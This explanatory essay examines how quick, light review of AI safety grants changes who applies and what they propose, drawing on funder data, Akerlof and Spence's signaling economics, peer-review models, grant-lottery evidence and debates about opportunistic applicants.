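# How light vetting of AI safety grants changes who applies and what they propose

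## How AI safety money is given out with little review

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Technical researchers study how to train a model to pursue the goals its developers intended (alignment), how to limit the damage if it pursues others (control), and how to understand what happens inside it (interpretability). AI governance researchers study laws, treaties and company practice. A good deal of money also goes to field-building, meaning the courses, fellowships and stipends that bring new people into the work. AI companies and government institutes employ some researchers, but many others depend on philanthropic grants.

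Some philanthropists award AI safety grants with light vetting, meaning they decide after hours or less of review and often check only for harm and conflicts of interest. They usually choose this approach because they worry that a slow, thorough process would reject the odd, early projects that turn out to matter most. But applicants can see how a funder decides, and some will adjust what they ask for and how they describe it.

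### Who pays

In 2017 donors gave around $9 million to AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 2026. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving, gave more than $400 million. (Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours.)

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. The couple's fortune still supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Alexander Berger links the new name to a wish to work with more donors, and says that donors other than Good Ventures gave over $200 million in 2025.

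The other funders are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds to distribute money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, pays for academic research. Manifund runs a website where anyone can see and fund proposals, and many individuals give on their own. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking or giving money, has rough figures for AI safety work alone, some guessed from public information. The average grant below is the total divided by the number of grants.

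| Funder | Given in 2025 | Number of grants | Average grant | Staff (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | 226 | about $1.8M | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | unknown | unknown | 13 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 89 | about $390,000 | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | about $370,000 | 2 |
| Manifund | $6M | 234 | about $26,000 | 1 |

Manifund, with one staff member, made slightly more grants than Coefficient Giving, with seventy. So most of the money passes through an organization with many staff to review it, while the small grants a newcomer would apply for get far less staff time each.

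Several of these funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Smith reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) that Coefficient Giving's founders and many of its early employees were sympathetic to the movement, though Berger told Smith that many staff now come from outside it. The movement's view that a small chance of a very large outcome can justify attention helped bring the organization to AI safety a decade ago, when most people found the subject strange. The same reasoning can make light vetting look attractive when it is applied to single grants.

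### From a personal gift to peer review

A donor's personal gift requires the least review, since nobody else has to agree and the donor decides how much to check. In *Lightcone Commons*, which announces a platform for donors to coordinate their giving, Habryka (2026) suggests that donors who want to pick projects directly spend about 50 hours on a funding round. He estimates about ten hours for those who choose among unfamiliar advisers, and two or three for those who bring an adviser they trust.

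In regranting, a funder gives an individual a budget, the individual picks the grants, and a central office briefly checks them before paying. Manifund's regrantors decide independently, and money can go out in days. Lightcone Commons has a similar scheme, in which the funder chooses whether the check is a manual review, a staff checklist or nothing. A regrantor there can also pay a project before a funding round. If the regrantor has paid $10,000 and the round later awards the project money, the first $10,000 of the award goes back into the regrantor's budget.

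An open call is a public invitation for anyone to apply. Lightspeed Grants, which Oliver Habryka launched in June 2023, is an example of a quick one. It had $5 million to give and took requests from $5,000 to $5 million. Habryka wrote in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (2023) that the form should take one to two hours and that applicants who opted into a faster track would hear back within 14 days. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy built on a cryptocurrency fortune, had run a larger open call in 2022.

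Staffed funds have grantmakers review applications, but the funds vary a lot in who does this and how. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants from 2017 to 2026, relied largely on people who spent most of their time on other work in the field. SFF hires temporary evaluators for each round, who each rank the projects. Each funder then decides which evaluators to follow and how closely. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Coefficient Giving has permanent staff who investigate a proposal and write a recommendation for a senior colleague to approve. Even there, formal cost-effectiveness estimates play a modest part. 80,000 Hours describes AI safety grantmakers as relying mostly on personal heuristics, gut feeling, talks with peers and the results of similar past grants. Grantmakers also call people who have worked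 with the applicant, because the applicant's own account may be biased.

Expert peer review is the most intensive form of grant vetting, and it is usual at public science agencies such as the US National Institutes of Health. Specialists score each written proposal against published criteria, a panel discusses the scores, and the applicant waits months for a decision. The large AI safety philanthropies mostly use neither peer review nor any written scoring rubric.

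Funders also change how much they vet grants. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, shortened its investigations in 2026, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute, though even this is far from light vetting in the strict sense.

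### Wrong grants and wrong refusals

A funder can err by backing a project it should have refused (a false positive) or by refusing one it should have backed (a false negative). Without more information about applicants, it can only trade one error for the other, since lowering the bar lets in more bad projects and raising it shuts out more good ones. Better information can reduce both errors, but gathering it takes time, and delay can also lose good projects. 80,000 Hours describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and started an organization with seed money from Coefficient Giving. Both had other offers, and the grantmaker involved thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them.

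Supporters of light vetting believe that a few projects produce most of the value and are hard to recognize early. Funders call the resulting strategy hits-based giving. In 2019 Coefficient Giving paid $250,000 to a side project of students connected with Stanford. The project became MATS, a research training program that has grown from a first cohort of five fellows to several cohorts a year of around 100 each. According to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, the LTFF was the first to fund Robert Miles's explainer videos on AI safety, when other funders doubted the value of communicating with the public about it. Those videos have since reached hundreds of thousands of people.

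The funders picked these successes themselves and don't say how many small early grants led nowhere. Not all such stories favor a quick decision. Mendel (2025), in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, describes an applicant who asked Coefficient Giving for $10,000 of computing time. After several conversations, Mendel instead gave him and a colleague $1 million, and they later founded Theorem, a software verification company. A funder who approved the original request in an afternoon would have saved time but missed the larger project.

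An invented example shows how the argument for light vetting works and where it is weak. Suppose 100 projects each ask for $50,000. Two would each do $10 million worth of good, and the other 98 would do none. Funding them all costs $5 million and does $20 million worth of good, for a net gain of $15 million. Suppose instead that a careful review rejects 80 projects, including one of the two good ones. The funder then spends $1 million and does $10 million worth of good. This wastes far less money, but the net gain is $9 million, which is $6 million lower.

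That comparison assumes the applicants stay the same. If news of the light vetting attracts another 400 worthless projects, funding everyone costs $25 million for the same $20 million of good. If careful review approves worthless projects at the same rate as before, it funds about 98 grants, spending $4.9 million for the same $10 million of good as before. So the case for light vetting can be sound with today's applicants but fail once people know how the money is given out and apply because of it.

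The numbers also hold only if a bad grant does nothing worse than waste money. Grantmakers have told 80,000 Hours that they regret some grants they consider harmful, such as those for advocacy that provoked a political backlash or poor research that discredited a promising approach. Fast funders therefore often keep a check for harm even after dropping other checks.

Light vetting can change what applicants do both before and after they get a grant. Suppose a fund offers $20,000 for six months of independent research and decides from a one-page form. People who know their idea is hopeless have more reason to apply to this fund than to one that would question them, and the fund can't tell them apart from other applicants by the form. This is adverse selection, in which the pool of applicants gets worse because applicants know more about themselves than the funder does. Moral hazard occurs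 after the money is paid, when a grantee does less than they proposed, or something else. For example, a capable person who applied sincerely might spend four of the six months on freelance jobs because nobody will ask. A closer look at the applications might keep out the hopeless ideas, but it wouldn't prevent the freelance work.

### More money, few people to review it

Very few people review these grants. Mendel reported that Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made $40 million of grants in 2024 and would make over $140 million in 2025 with three grant investigators, or roughly $47 million per investigator in 2025. Mendel thought the impact per dollar had stayed about the same as the team tripled in size, but he was judging his own team's work in a post meant to recruit more grantmakers. A low-confidence estimate from March 2026 is that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people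 worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants.

Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and warned that without the hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter who has sometimes evaluated grants for SFF was puzzled, because SFF's temporary evaluators investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. The commenter argued that either the job is easy enough for Coefficient Giving to do the same, or SFF is doing harm. Muehlhauser answered that most of the new staff time would go to finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes much longer than answering applications. He also knew of information that made him doubt some of SFF's choices, and wondered whether evaluators with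 more time would have made them, but neither he nor the commenter had measured results to cite.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025.

Far more money could come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It went public on November 19, 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The company has separately promised 5% of its own shares to a public-benefit fund, and possibly more if it meets revenue targets, according to Rao's *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares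 to public-benefit fund* (2026).

Charities can spend almost none of this money yet. The $112 billion is a pledge whose value moves with the share price, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The only specific gift in the ABC News story was a co-founder's planned donation to Trump Accounts, a US savings program for children. AI safety will also have to compete with global health and animal welfare for whatever money arrives. So far, AI safety grants have come mostly from older fortunes, above all that of Moskovitz and Tuna.

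### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

As the large sums grew, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), one of the best-known sources of small grants, shut down. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. The fund was part of EA Funds, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). People with an early idea could apply at any time without an introduction.

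The LTFF's managers announced in August 2026 that they were stepping back. The fund's outgoing head explained why in *Closing the LTFF*, noting that other managers might not fully agree. The managers had other work that they thought would do more good. Many of the grants they were keenest on, such as those to individuals, to for-profit companies or for work close to policy, were legally complex or put CEA's reputation at risk, and took a disproportionate amount of time. The head had begun to choose which grants to consider based on what CEA could handle. The post does not list bad applicants or misused grants among the reasons. The head also disputes that hours of evaluation are the main constraint on giving away billions well, and puts more weight on the field's ability to notice important things that others underrate.

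EA Funds opened a successor to the LTFF, the Transformative AI Fund, led by Lowe Lundin. It has a new full-time team, takes applications on a rolling basis and expects most grants to stay below $150,000. It has a new name because the LTFF's outgoing head thought the old fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, and that the new team should earn its own. About a quarter of the LTFF's remaining money goes to the new fund. The old managers will direct the rest, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, which has also imported most of the LTFF's live applications.

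Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund as well. It and the LTFF were the only funds that Giving What We Can, which advises donors, had relied on for reducing global catastrophic risks. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) says that Giving What We Can's assessment of the LTFF cannot carry over to a new team with a different scope. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements about being evaluated in 2026, but only a nuclear weapons policy fund was ready. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027, around when many Anthropic employees will first be free to give.

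## Why lighter review changes who applies

The Transformative AI Fund takes applications all year, so people with a project idea can decide at any time whether to apply. In economists' simple model of that decision, a person applies if the chance of getting the grant, multiplied by what the grant is worth to them, exceeds the cost of applying, which is mostly time. If a $50,000 grant is worth $50,000 to someone and applying takes time worth $1,000 to them, they should apply whenever their chance is above 2%.

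A grant can be worth much less to an applicant than the amount awarded. Someone who would leave a $45,000 job to do a project on a $50,000 grant gains $5,000, plus whatever they value in the work itself. If the gain is $5,000, an application that takes $1,000 worth of time is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 20%.

A proposal's chance of being funded depends on how the funder reviews it. A careful reviewer will probably spot the flaw in a weak proposal, so the applicant has little reason to send it, but a reviewer with twenty minutes will often miss the flaw. Light review can also help strong projects, since a hurried reviewer has less time to find reasons against an unusual idea, but people with strong projects would mostly have applied anyway. So a funder that switches to lighter review should expect most of its new applicants to have weaker projects.

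### What the extra strong projects cost

A hypothetical fund gives grants of $50,000. Its potential applicants are 100 people with strong projects and 2,000 with weak ones, and applying would cost each of them $1,000.

With careful review, the fund accepts 60% of strong projects and 1% of weak ones. An application is worth $30,000 on average for a strong project but only $500 for a weak one, which is less than the cost of applying. People with weak projects therefore don't apply, and the fund pays $3 million for 60 strong projects.

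Light review funds 80% of strong projects and 10% of weak ones. A weak application is now worth $5,000 on average, so everyone applies. The fund spends $14 million on 80 strong projects and 200 weak ones. It has gained 20 strong projects for an extra $11 million, or $550,000 per additional strong project.

Suppose the fund had first tested light review on last year's applications. Only people with strong projects applied last year, so the fund would have approved 80 of 100 proposals for $4 million, and the 20 extra projects would have seemed to cost just $50,000 each. The test would have missed the 2,000 weak projects, because their owners had no reason to apply under the old rules. A live trial has the same problem if few people have heard about it.

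| | Careful review | Light review, last year's applicants | Light review, once people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong projects applying | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weak projects applying | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Strong projects funded | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Weak projects funded | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Total cost | $3M | $4M | $14M |
| Cost per extra strong project | n/a | $50,000 | $550,000 |

Paying $550,000 for each extra strong project can still be sensible. If a strong project does $2 million worth of good and a weak one does none, light review has a net gain of $146 million, against $117 million for careful review. If a strong project does only $200,000 worth of good, careful review has the larger net gain, $9 million against $2 million. The two are equal when a strong project is worth $550,000. Funders who expect a few enormous successes can therefore accept many weak grants, as long as those grants are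 harmless. If each weak grant did $20,000 of damage on average, the price of an extra strong project would rise to $750,000. Counting the time that 2,000 more people spend on applications would add another $100,000.

The fund also needs the $14 million. With only $3 million, it could pay for 60 of the 280 projects that pass light review. If it chose among them at random, it would fund about 17 strong projects and 43 weak ones, compared with 60 strong ones under careful review. A weak project's chance would fall to 2.1%, still just high enough to make applying worthwhile. So light review suits a funder with more money than it can find good uses for. Coefficient Giving may be in that position, given Muehlhauser's warning that money goes unspent for lack of grantmakers, but a small fund with many applicants usually isn't.

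### Hidden quality and costly signals

The economics of hidden quality goes back to *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which describes a used-car market where sellers know whether a car is good and buyers don't. Buyers will pay only for average quality, which is too little for owners of the best cars, so those owners don't sell. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and owners of the next-best cars stop selling too.

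In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times as much to a buyer. At a price of 1, owners offer only the cars with quality below 1. These average 0.5, so they are worth 0.75 on average to buyers, who refuse to pay 1. The same thing happens at every other price, so nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

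A buyer who can't tell cars apart pays too little for a good one, but a funder who can't tell projects apart still pays a good one the full $50,000. The applicant pool gets worse because weak projects join it, while strong ones have no immediate reason to leave. Strong applicants may drop out later if the funder responds to bad grants by approving fewer applications or closing. Akerlof similarly noted that dishonest sellers harm a market by driving away honest business as well as by taking money from buyers.

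The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) recounts another of Akerlof's examples. In parts of India in the 1960s, local moneylenders charged twice the interest rates of the big cities. An outsider who borrowed in the city to lend at those higher rates, without knowing the borrowers, would attract the ones least likely to repay. A donor who is new to AI safety and announces quick grants has much the same problem, since people whom better-informed funders have turned down are free to apply.

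*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) examines how people can prove their quality by doing something difficult. In its example, an employer can't tell which workers produce 1 and which produce 2. Schooling adds nothing to what a worker produces, but it takes the more productive workers half as much effort. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. For a less productive worker, the effort of that schooling is equivalent to losing 1.5 in wages, which would leave 0.5, so they skip it and earn 1. For a more productive worker, the effort is equivalent to losing only 0.75, which leaves 1.25, so they get the schooling. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups. With a lower requirement everyone gets the schooling, and with a higher one nobody does.

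A grant proposal can work the same way if a convincing one is harder to write for a weak project than for a strong one. If both take the same effort, as in the invented fund, the application alone can't separate them. It then keeps weak projects out only because reviewers would probably reject them. If a fund drew its winners at random from all applicants, strong and weak projects would have the same chance for the same effort, so the application would deter both equally.

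Stiglitz studied what the less informed side can do. For example, an insurer can offer a cheap policy that covers only part of any loss and an expensive one that covers all of it, and customers choose between them based on how likely they think a loss is. Similarly, a funder might offer a small grant within days or a larger one after interviews, or pay in stages.

### Noisy review attracts applications

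The closest theory is in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation* (Adda and Ottaviani, 2024), which is about grants, unlike the work of Akerlof and Spence. Candidates know how good their own projects are and apply under the rule given above. Reviewers see only a noisy score for each project and fund the highest-scoring projects until the money runs out. Better projects are more likely to win, so candidates apply if their project's merit is above some threshold and stay out otherwise. For a candidate exactly at the threshold, the chance of winning equals the cost of applying divided by the value of the grant.

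Adda and Ottaviani prove that when the budget is fixed, noisier review always brings in more applications. For example, suppose a fund has 20 grants to give and there are 20 strong candidates. If review is accurate, the strong candidates get all the grants and nobody else applies. If review is noisier and each strong candidate has only a 70% chance, six grants are left for other people. If applying is worthwhile at any chance above 2%, as many as 300 weak candidates can compete for those six grants.

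If a funder instead sets a fixed standard and pays for everything that scores above it, applications may rise or fall, because noise helps people whose projects fall short of the standard and hurts people whose projects exceed it. If reviewers are equally likely to err up or down, applications rise whenever a chance of funding below 50% is enough to make applying worthwhile, as it will be for almost any grant with a short form.

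Adda and Ottaviani tested their theory at the European Research Council (ERC), which divides its budget among fields according to how many applications each receives. Before a reform in 2014, each field competed for money only with similar fields. Afterwards it competed with all of them. To measure noise, they took reviewers' grades from the Research Council of Norway and looked at how much reviewers in each field disagreed. After the reform, fields with noisier review gained applications relative to the others. An increase of one standard deviation in noise raised applications by about 0.4 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is a measure of the typical spread between fields.)

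This is good evidence that researchers respond to how predictable review is, but weaker evidence about light vetting, because no funder in the study cut its review time. The noise came from lasting differences between fields, such as greater disagreement among reviewers in the social sciences.

Adda and Ottaviani also consider candidates who can choose between two fields. If standards stay the same, a field attracts more talented people when its review becomes more accurate, because weaker candidates prefer the field with noisier review. By the same reasoning, a fund with light vetting alongside careful funds should expect more than its share of weak projects.

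Perfectly accurate review drives away all applicants if a funder always approves the same share of applications. Say the share is 20% and everyone knows exactly where they rank. The bottom 80% have no chance and don't apply. Now only a fifth of the remaining people can win, so most of them drop out too, and this continues until nobody applies. Adda and Ottaviani point out that this reverses Akerlof's story, because good applicants drive out bad ones and the process collapses when information is too good. A funder with a fixed sum to spend doesn't face this collapse.

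### More applications leave less time for each

A funder that intends to keep reviewing carefully can still end up with light review. Suppose the invented fund shortens its form so that applying costs $400 instead of $1,000. A 1% chance at $50,000 is worth $500 on average, so all 2,000 people with weak projects now apply. If review stayed as accurate as before, the fund would approve only 20 of them. But its reviewers now have 2,100 proposals to read instead of 100. If they have 200 hours in total, they can spend less than six minutes on each proposal, down from two hours. They make more mistakes, which raises a weak project's chance of approval and makes applying worthwhile for even more people.

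*Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) uses Adda and Ottaviani's model to analyze this loop in scientific journals. When submissions increase, editors have to ask more of their best reviewers or turn to less accurate ones. Either way, decisions become less reliable, and authors take a chance on submitting papers they would otherwise have sent elsewhere. A rise in the rewards of publishing therefore increases submissions by more than it would if review stayed equally accurate. A temporary surge also takes longer to fade, because the poor reviews it causes keep attracting papers.

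This result comes from a mathematical model, and nobody has measured the loop at an AI safety fund. The field does have the conditions for it, since funding is growing and few people are available to review proposals. Easier writing adds to the pressure. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) uses a similar model to show that when AI makes papers easier to write than to check, readers check a smaller share of them and rely more on authors' reputations.

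A fixed budget partly limits the loop, because each new applicant lowers everyone else's chance of funding until applying is no longer worthwhile. Reviewers still have to read everything that arrives before that point. A funder that adds money whenever it receives more proposals above its standard removes this limit.

Scientists may also apply more often as their chances get worse, because each needs a certain amount of funding. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* (2011) describes this at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), where success rates fell from 27% in 2002 to between 20% and 22% in 2004–2008, while the number of proposals grew by 40% from the 2001 level. Each scientist gains by submitting more proposals, but when everyone does it, they all lose time and the total funding stays the same.

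Bergstrom and Gross suggest paying reviewers so that journals can recruit more of them when submissions rise. Grantmakers already earn salaries, so a fund could in principle hire more of them as applications grow. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, it also helps to have an editor quickly reject some submissions first, provided the editor is reasonably accurate.

### The waste in long applications

A longer application might deter weak projects, but it also takes time from people with good ones. Adda and Ottaviani cite a survey of astronomers and psychologists who had applied to US science agencies, in which lead researchers spent an average of 116 hours on a proposal. Lightspeed Grants asked applicants for one to two hours. In 1921 the biochemist Otto Warburg, who was already prominent, sent a German science funder a single sentence saying that he needed 10,000 marks.

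Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, treat a grant round as a contest. Researchers put in effort to make their proposals stronger, and a strong proposal is easier to write about a good idea, as Spence's theory requires. The funder doesn't want the proposals themselves, so most of the effort is wasted. (In their main calculations, Gross and Bergstrom assume that researchers get a third of it back by sharpening their ideas.)

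Gross and Bergstrom find that the effort wasted on proposals can be comparable to the total value of the science the money supports, especially when only a few proposals can win. As awards become scarce, people with good ideas have to work harder to stand out from each other. If researchers also want grants for promotion or prestige, they work harder still, and the whole program can set science back. The exact amounts depend on numbers Gross and Bergstrom chose for illustration.

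They propose a partial lottery, in which reviewers decide only which proposals are good enough and a random draw picks the winners. Suppose 45% of proposals qualify and the funder can afford a third of those. Each applicant then has a third as much reason to put in effort as they would if every qualifying proposal won, and the wasted effort shrinks in proportion. But the winning projects are worse on average than the ones a full ranking would have picked.

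Shortening the application form may not save applicants much time. In 2014 Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of its applications, and Gross and Bergstrom report that researchers spent more time on them than before. The money was still scarce and valuable, so applicants still had reason to outdo each other. But when a fund approves most reasonable requests, an applicant gains little by polishing a proposal that would probably win anyway.

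A short form can also increase the total time spent applying, even if it saves time for each applicant. In the invented fund under careful review, 100 applicants put in $100,000 worth of time in total. If a much shorter form took each applicant only $100 worth of time but attracted all 2,100 people, the total would be $210,000. Gross and Bergstrom's model leaves out some of this increase because it takes the stock of project ideas as given, so it doesn't include people who think up a project because the money has become easy to get.

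### Good applicants who stay away

Demanding applications also put off some people with good projects. *Reforming competitive global public health funding* (2026) argues that smaller and newer organizations have to spend heavily just to learn how a funder's process works. Applicants outside English-speaking countries may have the extra work of writing in English. Calls that look open but suit established organizations damage trust and morale. These burdens are no lighter for applicants with better projects, so in Spence's terms they are bad signals, mostly showing who has money, staff and experience.

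Some people with strong projects also underestimate their chances. Suppose that 20 of the 100 people with strong projects in the invented fund are outsiders who don't apply under careful review because they assume they would be rejected. Careful review then funds 48 strong projects instead of 60, at a cost of $2.4 million. If all 20 apply once review becomes light, the fund gets 80 strong projects for $14 million, as before. That is 32 more strong projects than under careful review for an extra $11.6 million, or $362,500 each instead of $550,000. This makes light review a better deal, but a funder would need to know how many such outsiders there are, and they are hard to count because they haven't applied.

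The prospect of rejection can also deter people from applying. Adda and Ottaviani show how to add embarrassment to their model. If a refusal feels as bad as losing $2,000, the chance of success needed to make an application worthwhile, when it costs $1,000 to prepare, rises from 2% to about 5.8%. Making refusals less personal would therefore bring in more people, some with good projects and some without.

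### Evidence from grant lotteries

The best measurements of how applicants respond come from funders that have tried partial lotteries. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, began one in 2022 for its Small Research Grants of up to £10,000. Its Fellows judge whether each application meets a quality threshold, much as they did before, and the Academy then draws the winners at random from those that pass.

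Applications rose from around 600 before partial randomisation to more than 1,100 in the latest round, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Asian or Asian British researchers' share of applications rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards from 11% to 17%. Black or Black British researchers' share of applications rose from 3% to 4%. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028.

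Some of this growth might have happened anyway. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) therefore compared the small grants with two of the Academy's fellowship schemes, before and after the change. It found about 500 additional applicants a year. Numbers rose in every demographic group examined, and disproportionately among Asian and British Asian applicants. The comparison helps to rule out a general surge of interest in the Academy's funding, but not causes specific to the small grants, such as publicity about the lottery. Emond works for the Academy and helped to run the scheme.

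SmartyGrants' *Grants go random to beat bias* reported Emond's impression that the lottery had attracted people who "perhaps self-disqualified themselves in the past." Rejected applicants also seem to accept the result more readily, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). Both observations fit the idea that a lottery makes rejection easier to bear.

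The Academy's experience also shows why testing a new method on old applications can mislead. Before the trial, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke analyzed earlier rounds and found that random selection would not have changed awards by gender, ethnicity, institution or geography, according to Campus Morning Mail's *Brits trial lucky-dip for research funding*. After the lottery began, awards to Asian and Asian British researchers rose by six percentage points, as did applications from them. The increase in awards most likely came from a change in who applied, which an analysis of earlier applicants couldn't have predicted.

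Neither the Academy nor Thomas and colleagues report whether the new applicants were better or worse than the old ones. Around 60% of applications have passed the quality threshold in each round since the change. In a round of 1,100, that would be about 660, more than the total number of applications in a typical round before the lottery. If the Fellows kept the same standard, many of the newcomers must have had respectable projects. But the Academy gives no pass rate from before 2022, so average quality could still have fallen.

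Light vetting would probably attract a weaker mix of applications than the Academy's lottery did. The Fellows still turn away about 40% of applications, so someone with a hopeless project gains little from the draw. A funder that checks only for harm and conflicts of interest wouldn't reject such a project. Weak applicants would also have more to gain, since a typical LTFF grant was several times the Academy's maximum.

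A second British lottery had no such surge in applications. UKRI, the umbrella body for the UK's public research funders, describes the usual design as funding the top-ranked proposals first and then choosing at random among some of the rest (UKRI, 2025). The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) introduced this design in 2023 for a scheme called Pushing the Frontiers. The scheme received about 605 applications over four rounds, the same as over four rounds of the schemes it replaced (NERC, 2025). The share from ethnic groups other than white rose from 6.5% to 9.7%, and the share from people with a declared disability rose from 1.7% to 5.8%. NERC couldn't tell whether the lottery caused these increases.

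The total most likely stayed flat because NERC has quotas. Universities usually choose which proposals to put forward, so researchers can't all apply when their chances seem to improve. The number of awards also fell, from about 140 to 110, which made the scheme less attractive. Open calls for AI safety grants have no university quotas to limit applications.

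## Applicants who come for the money

The people with weak projects in the invented fund could all be sincere. Someone can believe in a hopeless idea, or know it is a long shot and apply because the form is short. An opportunistic entrant applies for the money and pretends to care about the funder's aim. In the spring of 2022, when the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX were giving away their fortune, effective altruists argued about how many such people there were. They argued about it again as Anthropic's listing approached. Most of their evidence was anecdotal.

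### Boasts about easy grants

The best-known warning is "The Vultures Are Circling", which CitizenTen posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2022. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (jenn, 2025) reprinted its main passage when the worry returned. CitizenTen described people boasting online about grants they had won by claiming to care about a cause. Others supposedly planned to fake an interest because $10,000 would help with their real goals. CitizenTen had also heard of groups on Discord, a chat service, that traded tips on gaming the admissions process for grants. One temptation was the Atlas Fellowship, which offered unconditional $50,000 scholarships.

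The post linked to none of these boasts, and its quotations seem to be paraphrases, since they contain placeholders such as "x" where the cause should be. When a commenter asked how common the problem was, CitizenTen replied that the evidence was hearsay, anecdotes and conversations, and that such behavior was not yet very common. The post itself had said that sincere people far outnumbered the rest. CitizenTen also agreed with another commenter that publicizing the problem could make it worse by telling more people about the easy money.

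Rosenfeld (2022) gives testimony closer to first hand in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*. He had heard people discuss, perhaps as a joke, whether to pretend to be effective altruists for a free trip. He had also spoken to several organizers who weren't convinced of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, but went along with it for the money. These organizers are harder to classify than CitizenTen's boasters, because many people do good work for causes they only half believe in, and the organizers may well have done the work that funders paid for.

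Both writers were describing the loss of a costly signal of the kind Spence studied. A few years earlier, joining effective altruism usually meant giving money away, which put off anyone who didn't care about its aims. MacAskill (2022), in *EA and the current funding situation*, makes the same point about frugal living, which is easier for a morally motivated person than for someone who is faking. Once a student could get paid work and free flights by joining, membership was no longer much evidence of sharing those aims. But Benjamin Todd, commenting on Rosenfeld's post, noted that frugality had also kept out people with dependents or from low-income backgrounds.

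### Would opportunists take over?

In May 2022 Ben Kuhn argued that the new money posed a bigger risk by attracting opportunists than by causing bad publicity or motivated reasoning. He first acknowledged that if opportunists took half of all grant money, the other half would still fund useful work, and that a factor of two matters little when some projects do hundreds of times as much good as others.

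Kuhn thought the opportunists' share wouldn't stay at half, because they want power as well as money. They put all their effort into getting power, while sincere people put some of theirs into improving the world, so the opportunists advance faster. They prefer to work with people like themselves, who are less likely to expose them, and they distort the information that reaches decision-makers. Sincere people find the atmosphere unpleasant and leave. Kuhn expected the opportunists' share to approach 100% unless someone intervened.

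Kuhn took this pattern from large companies, where ambitious managers can crowd out people who care about the company's goals. A friend had told him about a group at a well-known company that almost all the ordinary staff considered extremely incompetent, largely because of poor management. When the group's manager was up for promotion, senior people from other groups signed a memo opposing it. The company refused the promotion but approved it in the next round. Kuhn had less evidence about effective altruism. Several people had told him of others who said they could get free things by saying a few of the right words. One well-funded grantee admitted that the case for their project was tenuous by the donors' own standards, though Kuhn expected the project to do a lot of good if it succeeded.

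A commenter objected that opportunists would have trouble gaining power, because a grantee has to show results to get more money. MacAskill likewise expected that many seed grants wouldn't be renewed. Refusing a renewal doesn't recover the first grant, however, and results in AI safety research can take years to judge. Another commenter asked which AI safety organizations had lost funding for lack of results. The replies named two and mentioned others that weren't public.

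Much depends on renewals, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a fund supports 100 people at a time, 10 of them opportunists. Each year it renews the grants of 70% of one group and 40% of the other, then fills the empty places with newcomers.

| Group renewed more often | Opportunists among newcomers | Opportunists among grantees in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere people | Always 20% | 11% |
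| Opportunists | Always 20% | 33% |
| Sincere people | Same as among current grantees | Falls toward 0% |
| Opportunists | Same as among current grantees | Rises toward 100% |

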